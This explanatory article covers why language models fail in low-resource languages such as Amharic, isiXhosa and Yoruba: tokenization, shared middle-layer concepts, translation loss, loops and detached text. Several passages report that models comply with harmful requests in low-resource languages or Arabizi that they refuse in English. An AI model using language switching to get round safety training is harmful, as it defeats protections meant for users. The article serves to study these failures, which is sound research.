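# How language models fail in low-resource languages, and whether those failures resemble misalignment

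## What a low-resource language is, and when its text is out of distribution

A low-resource language is one with very little text in the data from which language models learn. Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba all count as low-resource, though each has tens of millions of speakers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from English and a few dozen other languages. Most will still answer a request in almost any written language, but in low-resource ones the answer is often faulty. Some faults are easy to see, such as a phrase that repeats until the answer reaches its length limit. Others affect safety, because a model may carry out a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

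### How a language model is made and used

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a piece of text, anything from a single byte to a whole word, and a program known as a tokenizer cuts every text into tokens from a fixed list. Common English words usually take one token each, while words in a rare language tend to break into several (the average number per word is the tokenizer's fertility for that language). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns to every token on the list a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text x of N tokens is the product of these steps:

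p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on a very large collection of text, adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text, so it might follow a question with a list of further questions. Developers therefore use instruction training, which trains the model on examples of requests with good answers. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, partly through written examples and partly through rewards for answers that raters prefer. These later stages change the same parameters but use much less text than pretraining.

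A program generates an answer by decoding, which means picking one token at a time from the model's probabilities. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, so the same request gives the same answer every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would choose the second candidate about three times in ten. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model predicts again. The program stops only when the model produces a special end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit.

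*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses greedy decoding, as many safety studies do. This makes its results repeatable, but a single greedy answer doesn't show how much the answers would vary under sampling.

### Resource tiers

Most researchers sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. It is a sensible place to look, since Common Crawl's pages, usually after filtering by others, have been by Common Crawl's own account a primary source of training data for many large models. Aziz and colleagues use the usual cutoffs:

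| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hindi |
| Low-resource | under 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala |

Languages in the lowest tier can have very little text on the web. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) gives shares of 0.0095% for Swahili, 0.0011% for isiZulu and 0.0007% for isiXhosa. The February 2026 crawl held 2.1 billion pages, according to Common Crawl (2026). If those shares held for that crawl, it would contain about 23,000 pages in isiZulu and 15,000 in isiXhosa. English would have nearly 900 million, based on the 42% share that *African languages just hit their highest-ever representation on the web* (2026) reports for January. The same post gives the 29 African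 languages that the crawl's detector found a combined share of 0.057%, a record high.

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists Latvian at 0.0882%, which is also under the 0.1% line but more than a hundred times the share of isiXhosa. A result that holds on average across low-resource languages may therefore describe neither language well.

The number of speakers is a separate measure. In the figures below, those for Estonian and Maltese come from *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* and count native speakers in the European Union. The other three come from *UnifiedCrawl* (2024), a project that extracted rare-language text from Common Crawl.

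| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.1285% | 1 million |
| Maltese | 0.0044% | 0.6 million |
| Amharic | 0.0036% | 60 million |
| isiZulu | 0.0016% | 30 million |
| Yoruba | 0.0011% | 50 million |

Estonian's share of the text is about 36 times Amharic's, though Estonian has a sixtieth as many speakers. Even languages with very many speakers can be underrepresented. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a filtered version of Common Crawl, found that Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, was not among the top 20 languages after English.

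### Why the share is a rough guide

Whether a language's text is out of distribution for a given model depends on what that model was trained on, and developers rarely publish their training mixtures. Aziz and colleagues give this as their reason for using Common Crawl instead. A training set can differ greatly from the crawl, because each team extracts and filters the pages in its own way. *UnifiedCrawl* compares four collections derived from Common Crawl, which hold 0.1, 1, 160 and 900 megabytes of Yoruba. The last figure is the project's own and covers 43 crawls before the removal of duplicates, which for Amharic shrank 4 gigabytes to 600 megabytes. Two models could therefore have been trained on very different amounts of Yoruba even if their developers both started from Common Crawl.

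Each language's reported share of Common Crawl also contains errors. Common Crawl labels its HTML pages with Compact Language Detector 2, a program that can recognise 160 languages and up to three on one page. The official percentages count only each page's main language. *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) applied the same detector to noisy web text and expected a high percentage of wrong labels. A few thousand mislabelled pages make no difference to the figure for German, but they could change the one for isiXhosa considerably.

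There is also no universal cutoff between tiers, as *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes. Because that paper counts websites instead of crawled pages, it puts Hindi at 0.04% and classes it as low-resource, while Aziz and colleagues place it in the middle tier. The main table of *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classes Bengali as medium-resource, but MultiJail, an older set of harmful test prompts that the same paper lists, classes it as low-resource.

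Still, the alternatives to these tiers are not obviously better. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor sign of how much text exists, and that Common Crawl gives a better one. The figures in *UnifiedCrawl* support this. The Amharic and Yoruba Wikipedias are both about 20 megabytes, but the project found over four times as much Amharic as Yoruba on the web. The tiers are good enough to separate German from Yoruba but much less useful for ranking Yoruba against isiZulu.

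### Out of distribution, and relative to what

Text is out of distribution when it is unlike the data from which a model learned. This is a matter of degree, and for pretraining there is a natural measure of it, perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. *UnifiedCrawl* reports perplexity on Amharic for two XGLM models. The smaller model, with 564 million parameters and no Amharic in its pretraining data, had a perplexity of 14,974.7. The larger, with 4.5 billion parameters and some Amharic in its data, had a perplexity of 35.6.

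Size could account for part of that gap, but when the project trained the small model further with a single pass over its own Amharic collection, the perplexity fell to about 105. That figure comes from the training process itself and may be slightly too low, but most of the difficulty evidently came from the missing text. Although the model became much better at predicting Amharic, it scored zero on a test of Amharic question answering both before and after the extra training.

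Having some text in Amharic, or any other language, in its pretraining data doesn't guarantee that a model will be competent in that language. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) compared two large multilingual models with bigram models, which predict each token from only the one before it. One of the large models did worse than the bigrams in 24% of its languages, and the other did worse in 43%. Both are from an earlier generation, and newer models may well do better, but the results show that a "multilingual" model can be very poor at predicting text in many of its languages.

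Safety training has its own, much narrower distribution. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) finds that most data for it is in English or Chinese. Of 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Developers may have done work they did not report, or done more since. But the report on Meta's Llama 3, one of the survey's examples, gives adversarial test results for only eight languages, six of them high-resource. Others have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which is not among the eight.

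A language can be present in pretraining and almost absent from safety training. A model may, for example, have been trained on enough Swahili web text to follow a request and write a usable reply, but never on a refusal in Swahili. Whether it refuses a harmful request in Swahili then depends on whether its English safety training carries over. Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's capabilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) took this term from earlier work on jailbreaks and applied it to low-resource languages. The term does not cover languages the model cannot understand at all, because a missing refusal there is just part of its general inability to use the language.

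The survey by Yong and colleagues cites work in which training against toxic or biased text transferred quite well between languages, while refusal training did not. It treats this difference as an open problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) still describes the transfer of safety from English as unreliable, especially to lower-resource languages.

### Language, script, topic and style

Language is only one of the ways a request can be far from the training data. The harmless question "How can I cook beans?" is *Ninawezaje kupika maharagwe?* in Swahili and *Ndingazipheka njani iimbotyi?* in isiXhosa. The three versions have the same meaning, topic, plain style and Latin alphabet, and differ only in language. The English version is very close to the training data, the Swahili version is farther away, and the isiXhosa version is farther still. If a model answers the English question but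 fails on the isiXhosa one, the topic is not the cause.

Languages can also differ in script. Amharic uses the Ge'ez script (*AfroBench*, 2023), whereas isiXhosa, isiZulu and Yoruba use Latin letters, so comparing English with Amharic changes both language and script. Script can matter even within one language. The survey by Yong and colleagues describes models that behaved safely in Arabic script but answered harmful requests in Arabizi, the Latin spelling that many Arabic speakers use online.

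Topic and style are harder to separate from language because the online text in low-resource languages is an unusual mix. *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that the clean text often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings, and that the rest contains an unusual amount of pornography and nonsense. A verse of scripture in isiXhosa could therefore be more familiar to a model than the question about beans, and a text message full of abbreviations could be less familiar than either. This is inferred from the sources of the text, not measured. A poor answer in isiXhosa may therefore come partly from an unfamiliar topic or style, and a translated test prompt, which keeps the topic and style of the English original, may be out of distribution in both of these as well as in language.

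### The failures in question

Models in low-resource languages go wrong in five main ways:

- Repetition: the answer gets stuck on a word or phrase.
- Truncation: the answer stops too early, or there is no answer at all.
- Language confusion: all or part of the answer is in a language the user did not ask for.
- Detached text: the answer is fluent but has lost its connection to the request.
- Unsafe compliance: the model answers a harmful request that it would refuse in English.

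Repetition, truncation and language confusion are surface failures, which a reader can notice without judging the content. The five failures can also overlap with one another and with ordinary misreading. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's unclear answers in low-resource languages included repeated phrases, English translations of the request in place of a reply, and an answer that treated a request for a computer script as one about a play.

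These failures have three possible causes. The model may be unable to read the request or write the answer well enough. It may have that ability, but its safety training may not have carried over to the language. Most worryingly, it may be misaligned, meaning that it competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A single answer is often not enough to tell which cause is responsible. A model that complies with a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and failed to act on it, and Aziz and colleagues point out that the two look identical from outside. Testing harmless requests in the same language is a first check, because a model that handles those well is unlikely to be failing on the harmful ones due to poor language ability.

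## How text in a rare language passes through a model

A user might ask a language model እንዴት ነህ?, which is Amharic for "How are you?" when addressed to a man. The model splits the text into tokens, turns the tokens into lists of numbers, reworks those numbers layer by layer, and turns the result back into Amharic tokens. It may lose the question's meaning while processing the input, or it may arrive at a good answer and be unable to write it in Amharic. In both cases the user sees only a bad Amharic sentence.

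### Splitting the sentence into tokens

Developers usually build a tokenizer's list from the letter sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. English words are frequent enough to get entries of their own, but most Amharic words are not. When nothing on the list fits, many tokenizers fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an English letter takes one byte and a letter of the Ge'ez script takes three. A tokenizer with common English words but no Ge'ez on its list would split the question like this (the bytes are in hexadecimal notation):

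| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | How are you? | እንዴት ነህ? |
| Tokens | How · are · you · ? | E1 · 8A · A5 · E1 · 8A · 95 · E1 · 8B · B4 · E1 · 89 · B5 · 20 · E1 · 8A · 90 · E1 · 88 · 85 · 3F |
| Number of tokens | 4 | 20 |

Excluding the space and the question mark, the fertility is 1 token per word for the English question and 9 for the Amharic one. The Amharic figure is the worst case, because a tokenizer whose sample of text included some Amharic will have longer tokens for common byte sequences, and so a lower fertility.

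The split loses no information, since the 20 bytes encode the question exactly. But "How" is a single token that the model saw many times in training, whereas it must assemble እንዴት from 12 pieces. Four of those are the byte E1, which begins every letter in the sentence and so carries almost no information. The longer sequence also reaches any length limit sooner. Languages in Latin script, such as isiXhosa, mostly avoid the byte problem, but a tokenizer built for English may still split their words at points unrelated to their grammar. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) cites earlier work in which high fertility was associated with weaker performance, especially in low-resource languages and those with complex word forms.

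Working in bytes can cause more visible errors when the model writes. To produce the Amharic letter ነ, it has to pick the bytes E1, 8A and 90 in order. If it picks 95 instead of 90, the result is ን, another Amharic letter, and the word is misspelt. If it picks 80 instead of 8A, the result is တ, a Burmese letter. If it leaves out the last byte, the remaining two don't form a letter, and the screen shows a replacement mark such as �. These examples are worked out from the encoding rules, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

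### The middle layers

After tokenization, the model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds a correction that depends on the vector itself and on the vectors of earlier tokens. The model uses the final vector to calculate the probabilities for the next token. In the largest version of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, each vector has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers.

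Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, investigated whether these vectors correspond to any particular language along the way. They used the logit lens, a method that treats the vector from a middle layer as if it had come from the last one:

p_j = softmax( U · h_j )

Here h_j is the vector after layer j, U is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each prompt had one obvious next word. In the translation task, for example, a prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* for the model to translate.

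In the largest model, the lens favoured no particular word in the first 40 layers. From layers 41 to 70, it gave the highest probability to the English version of the right word, such as "flower". The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers. The smaller Llama 2 models behaved similarly, and the pattern held for all the models when the answer had to be in German, French or Russian.

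Wendler and colleagues describe the middle layers of Llama 2 as a space of concepts. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English and back, because most of what the middle layers held was not a word in any language. They measured how closely each vector lined up with the vectors of the tokens on the list, on a scale where an average token scores 100%, and the middle layers scored only about 20%. The concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because English made up 89.7% of the training text.

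Tokenization also seems to affect the detour through English, which was less marked when the target language had whole-word tokens of its own. The researchers chose Chinese test words that were all single tokens, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones were. Since Russian has so few whole-word tokens, Amharic very likely has even fewer.

The logit lens can only read a vector, not show that later layers use what it finds there. Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this with activation patching, copying a vector from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changed to match. According to *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), they found that concepts in the middle layers were independent of any one language but aligned with English. Another test used steering, which adds a vector to a model's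 activations to change its output. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) cites work by Schut and colleagues in which steering vectors learned in English carried over to other languages more reliably.

However, the shared space is more English in some models than in others. Wendler and colleagues compared the English word only with the word in the target language, so no third language could show up in their results. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted a correct word in any of 36 languages. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct middle-layer answers in Llama 3.1 8B but only 30.7% in Aya-23 8B, which its developers tuned for 23 languages. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites evidence that Swallow, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 2, falls back on its dominant training language rather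 than English. The middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to be largely language-neutral, though *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) adds that English features still dominate the early and output layers.

On this evidence, models share concepts between languages, with a bias towards the languages most common in their training data. The evidence for an internal monologue in English is much weaker. Shared concepts would explain how a skill learned in English can work in Amharic at all. They could also let a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in Yoruba, using the same harmfulness direction in its activations as in English. But most of these experiments used high-resource languages, and they don't show that a model preserves the meaning of an Amharic sentence when it maps the sentence into the shared space.

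### Getting the answer into the target language

Bafna and colleagues propose that a model first solves a task in a way that hardly depends on the output language, and then translates the solution into that language in its last few layers. They hypothesize that much of the poor output in low-resource languages comes from the translation stage, where the model has the right content but fails to express it.

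They tested this on the translation of single words. The 400 test words came from English, and Google Translate supplied the equivalents in every other language. Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23 8B then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 target languages, which makes 108 language pairs. An answer counted as solved if the logit lens found a correct equivalent at any earlier layer, in any language except the source. It counted as a final success only if the model's actual output was correct in the target language. The share of failures due to expression is then:

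translation loss proportion = (words solved in an earlier layer − words correct at the end) ÷ words wrong at the end

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 words right in its final output but had solved 72, including those 30, at an earlier layer. Then 42 of its 70 failures, or 60%, were failures to express the answer. The other 28 words were not correct at any layer.

Failures of expression made up more than half of all failures in 78% of the language pairs for Llama 3.1 and in 65% for Aya-23. The highest share was 91.1%, for Llama 3.1 translating from Spanish into Marathi. When the source language was Telugu, though, Aya-23 evidently didn't understand the words. It solved only 25.3% of them at some earlier layer, compared with 84.6% when the words were in Spanish, and it did badly even when the target was a high-resource language such as French. Llama 3.1 handled Telugu much better, although its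 developers tuned it for only eight languages.

The exact proportions should be treated with caution. The test is easier for the earlier layers to pass, because a match in any of dozens of languages counts, while the final answer has to match in just one. The test may also be too strict about the final answer, since a correct word counts as a failure of expression if it is missing from Google Translate's list of synonyms for a low-resource language. The two stages are also not fully separate. Aya-23 solved 32.9 percentage points fewer Spanish words when the target was Amharic than when it was English, which should not happen if the first stage ignores the output language. Bafna and colleagues also say that they have shown this only for single words, where a correct intermediate answer is easy to identify. It would be much harder to identify one for a paragraph of advice.

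Size seems to help mainly with expression. In four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved about as many words in its earlier layers as the 8-billion-parameter version, but got more of them right in its output. Failures of expression still accounted for a large share of the larger model's errors.

### Translating in both directions

Researchers can also separate the two failures without looking inside the model, by changing only the input language or only the output language. A model that translates Tamil into English well but English into Tamil badly can read Tamil but has trouble writing it. If a model translates other languages into English well but fails on Khmer, it can write English, so the trouble must lie in reading Khmer.

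The study by Qian and Scherrer contains results of this kind, although they designed it for another purpose. They ran 15 models, including Google Translate, on 22 language pairs with 3,000 sentences each. They scored the output mainly with COMET, a program trained to imitate human ratings of translations. The table gives some of the scores, where higher is better:

| Model | English to Tamil | Tamil to English | Khmer to English |
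|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (chat mode) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The columns use different sentences, and COMET scores may not be comparable across languages, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns. Tower-Plus, which its developers tuned for translation, is only slightly behind the best models when translating from Tamil but far behind when translating into it. Aya Expanse is close to the best in both directions with Tamil, but it fails at translating from Khmer. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek do well throughout, so not all current models have these weaknesses.

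Qian and Scherrer themselves look for the cause in the tokenizer. They define the token activation rate of a language as the share of the tokenizer's list that appears in a sample of text in that language:

token activation rate = different tokens used in the sample ÷ all tokens on the list

Qian and Scherrer's Arabic sample, for example, used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3 4B's vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly all models, and translation quality dropped in pairs that involved them. For each model, they added the rates of the two languages in a pair and correlated the sum with the pair's COMET score. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.72, except in DeepSeek's chat mode, where the correlation was 0.32 and not statistically significant. In many of the models, translation was also worse between languages with very different grammar.

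The activation rate is computed from only a tokenizer and some text, so despite its name, it doesn't measure activity inside the model. Qian and Scherrer use it as a stand-in for the amount of training data in each language, which most developers keep secret. In two models with published figures, ranking ten languages by activation rate gave roughly the same order as ranking them by training data, with rank correlations of 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.67 for EuroLLM. Qian and Scherrer state that this is a correlation and that they haven't shown a cause. There were also clear exceptions. For example, Gujarati had a higher rate than Tamil in BLOOMZ, although it made up 0.07% of the training data and Tamil made up 0.50%. Script probably matters too, since a language written in Latin letters, unlike one written in Khmer script, can reuse pieces of English words. A low rate may therefore reflect little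 training data, an unshared script or both.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tended to write more steps when the target language had a low activation rate, though the correlation was weak (−0.26 across four models). For English to Tamil, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.78, against 0.67 for the ordinary version. But the extra steps did not always help. DeepSeek's reasoning mode tended to do worst relative to its chat mode on the language pairs where it reasoned most. From Arabic to Hebrew, its score fell from 0.79 in chat mode to 0.67 in reasoning mode.

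### When only the input is in a rare language

A task with a fixed set of English answers removes most of the problem of expression, so a drop in accuracy points to trouble with the input. Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, used a task of this kind. They gave three vision-language models, which read both text and images, a claim together with written evidence and pictures. The model had to reply that the evidence supported the claim, that it refuted the claim, or that there was not enough information. Google's translation service translated 2,442 English test cases into eight other languages, and the researchers tried every combination of claim language and evidence language while keeping the pictures the same. With the claim in English, the accuracy was as follows:

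| Language of the evidence | Qwen3-VL 4B | Gemma 4 E2B | LFM2-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.0% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 46.6% | 44.9% |
| Japanese | 51.8% | 46.0% | 40.7% |
| Javanese | 47.7% | 39.7% | 32.4% |
| Welsh | 43.2% | 37.1% | 31.9% |
| Māori | 38.7% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Tigrinya | 37.0% | 35.3% | 30.7% |

A program that always answered "refuted" would score 33.8%. Qwen3-VL beats that by about 21 points with English evidence but by only 3 with Tigrinya evidence. The other two models score lower with English evidence and are also close to guessing with Tigrinya evidence. Tigrinya uses the Ge'ez script, so it has the same potential tokenization problem as Amharic. But an unfamiliar script can't fully explain the low scores, because Māori uses Latin letters and its scores are almost as low.

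Part of the drop may come from the translations. GPT-5.4 Mini, used as a judge, scored the Māori evidence 76.6 out of 100 for preserving the English meaning, compared with 90.3 for the Japanese. Trieu and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a failure to understand the text from a failure to connect it with the pictures. Both are failures to use the evidence, and have little to do with the model's ability to write Māori.

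The study also offers some evidence about the middle layers in genuinely low-resource languages. In 372 further cases, Trieu and colleagues compared the model's vectors for the translated evidence with its vectors for the same evidence in English. Qwen3-VL was less accurate in languages where the average difference was larger, with a correlation of −0.986 across the evidence languages. This is what one would expect if evidence in Māori or Tigrinya ends up far from its English counterpart in the shared space.

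The attempted repair, ORBIT, adds the average difference back to the vectors at layer 8, which moves them towards English. It raised accuracy with low-resource evidence by an average of 2.1 points in Qwen3-VL, 1.7 in Gemma 4 and 3.9 in LFM2-VL. The translations stayed the same, so at least some of the lost accuracy was due to the models. But the gains were small compared with the losses, so most of what goes wrong is not a simple shift that one vector per language can undo. Asking Qwen3-VL to translate the evidence into English before judging it raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, perhaps because the model couldn't read the evidence well enough to translate it.

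All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Trieu and colleagues chose small models because fact-checking organisations with little computing power could run them locally, and they note that recent large commercial models handle changes of language better.

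## Answers that repeat themselves or stop too early

A model that misreads a question in Māori, or lacks the words to answer it, still has to produce a next token. When no new token is a clearly likely continuation, the most probable one may repeat the phrase the model has just written, which starts a loop, or begin a stock sentence unrelated to the question. It may also be the end-of-text token, which ends the answer early or leaves it empty.

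### How a loop starts and keeps going

Suppose a user asks in isiXhosa how to cook beans, and the model has just written the isiXhosa for "Boil the beans." Suppose also that the training texts go on to a new step 70% of the time and repeat the last one 30% of the time (all probabilities here are invented). A model that is good at isiXhosa gives the correct new step a probability of 0.70, so greedy decoding picks it. A model that is poor at isiXhosa can't distinguish the correct step from four others, so it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. It can copy the last step without this ability, because the phrase is already in the answer, so the copy still has a probability of 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore picks the copy, even though the five new steps have a combined probability of 0.70.

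Each copy then makes another one more probable, since a text that has already repeated itself often carries on doing so:

| Times the phrase has appeared | Probability of another copy | Probability of each new step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

With greedy decoding, the answer repeats "Boil the beans" until it reaches its length limit. Sampling would usually avoid this, because the chance of four copies in a row is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 11%. But a sampled answer that has already used the phrase four times has only a 5% chance of producing something different at the next step.

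The even spread follows a result by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*. They consider a learner that cannot tell n hard actions apart, and an easy action that the training data takes with probability p. The learner fits the data best by giving p to the easy action and (1 − p)/n to each hard one. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy action whenever

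p > (1 − p)/n

Pipis and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate walks through a maze with five corridors leading from a junction. At each step, the walks in the training data moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. The network learned how to go back, but not which corridor to take. Under greedy decoding, it often shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a corridor at random. The loops almost disappeared in a maze with shorter corridors, which made the right one easier to learn.

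The same experiments may explain why the probability of a copy rises. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that looped forever, the network's probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Pretraining text also contains some passages that repeat many times, so a language model could learn the same tendency from very little of this text.

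Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, all five corridors were equally good choices, but the network slightly favoured one and tended to favour it again whenever it came back. Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in a real model, which made a mistake in a mathematics problem, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

None of these experiments used a low-resource language, so we can only infer, though the inference is a natural one, that scarce text makes the right next word in isiXhosa hard to learn in the same way as the right corridor in the maze. The maze experiment does show that a network can loop without having a goal, because this one was only imitating walks.

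### The fallback order

The idea that loops and invented facts are related comes from Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*. They treat both as fallbacks, meaning what a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. To study them, they gave models four kinds of task that would exhaust their knowledge:

- 95 trivia questions, such as one on the colours of the Olympic rings, each with at most 15 correct answers. The prompt asked for 25.
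- 100 list questions whose answers came from Wikipedia.
- List questions about people and things that don't exist, so that every answer was wrong.
- Biographies of 125 subjects, from famous to very obscure.

Ivgi and colleagues tested Pythia, a research family with eight sizes and saved copies from 154 points in pretraining, along with OLMo, Llama 2, Llama 3 and instruction-trained versions of these families. They mostly used greedy decoding and labelled each fact in an answer as correct, invented or repeated, counting every appearance after the first as a repeat.

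Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented answers more often. On the questions about nonexistent subjects, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. The same shift happened during training. At 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia 6.9B mostly repeated facts, and with more training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction training generally had the same effect, although the largest Llama 3 model often stopped early or changed the subject instead.

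When Ivgi and colleagues stopped specifying the number of answers in the trivia prompts, repeats still fell with the size of the Pythia model, from 16.4 to 9.7, and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. So the result doesn't seem to depend on asking for 25 answers where far fewer exist.

Within a single answer, the order was reversed. Pythia 12B almost always began with correct facts, moved on to invented ones and ended by repeating itself. In biographies the change was more gradual, and the model reworded earlier sentences before copying them exactly. For every combination of model and task, the order differed significantly from random (p < 10⁻⁸). Part of this order follows from how the labels are defined, since a repeat can never come first, but the definitions don't require inventions to come before repeats.

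Ivgi and colleagues attribute the shift towards loops to growing uncertainty, but they didn't measure uncertainty directly. In these tasks, the answer also gets longer as the model runs out of facts. A longer answer contains more phrases to copy, which makes copying more likely and could explain some of the shift even without growing uncertainty.

They report no tests in low-resource languages, and their example prompts are all in English. Later work supports parts of the order, but it did not test low-resource languages either. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for schools, Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. At low temperature, which makes sampling nearly greedy, the rates were 76% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. Harder problems also produced more loops. With greedy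 decoding, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study mainly of DeepSeek and Qwen models, found that a model's reasoning starts to repeat before its wording does, much as in the biographies.

But more advanced models don't always loop less. Pipis and colleagues observe that loops, which had become rarer as instruction training improved, became severe again in reasoning models, whose training data includes backtracking. They didn't count invented facts, so their results cover only the looping half of the order.

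### Detached text in translation

If weaker models loop, one might expect loops to dominate in the languages a model knows least. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, found something different. They studied M2M-100, a family of translation models from before the spread of chatbots, on 32 languages paired with English in both directions. They use "hallucination" both for detached text and for translations that loop. The average rates were:

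| Model | Low-resource pairs | Median low-resource pair | High-resource pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.010% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0% |

The medians are much lower than the averages, so a few very bad language pairs account for most of the low-resource hallucinations. Some pairs without English were even worse. The middle-sized model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to isiZulu.

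In low-resource pairs, detached text made up a larger share of the hallucinations and loops a smaller one. To find detached text, Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+, which estimates how much each predicted word depends on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. A model that has learned to write plausible Tamil can continue a Tamil sentence from its opening words alone. If it uses little of the source, the result may be fluent but unrelated to the source. This happened more often when the models translated out of English. The middle-sized model hallucinated in 4.1% of translations out of English and 2.3% of translations into English.

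Some of the detached text came from the training data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same toxic sentences appeared as translations of several different sources, even in different models. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches in the web text behind the models' training data. Ivgi and colleagues looked for memorised text in their own experiments and found none. They suggested that memorised text comes from out-of-distribution inputs, which could well include sentences in a rare language.

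The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Loops made up a smaller share of hallucinations in low-resource pairs than in high-resource pairs, but hallucinations were far more frequent in low-resource pairs. If only 1% of the smallest model's hallucinations in low-resource pairs were loops, loops would still affect 0.15% of those translations, six times the model's rate of hallucinations of any kind in high-resource pairs. Loops may therefore be more common in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, even though detached text is more common than loops in low-resource languages.

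The tasks also differ. Ivgi and colleagues saw most repeats late in long answers, and a single translated sentence leaves little room for a loop. A model may also know enough Tamil to write a fluent sentence but not enough to keep it faithful to the source. If the fallback account is right, such a model should produce fluent text detached from the source, while one that cannot write fluent Tamil should loop. An experiment could test this by varying how well a model writes a language and how well it reads it, but neither study did.

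It is also unclear how far the M2M results apply to chatbots. Guerreiro and colleagues couldn't run ALTI+ on ChatGPT because the method needs access to a model's internals. They gave the March 2023 version slightly altered English sentences to translate, some with misspellings. Its worst failures were mostly translations into the wrong language, output that ran on too long and failed attempts to translate. Sampling another translation fixed the vast majority of them.

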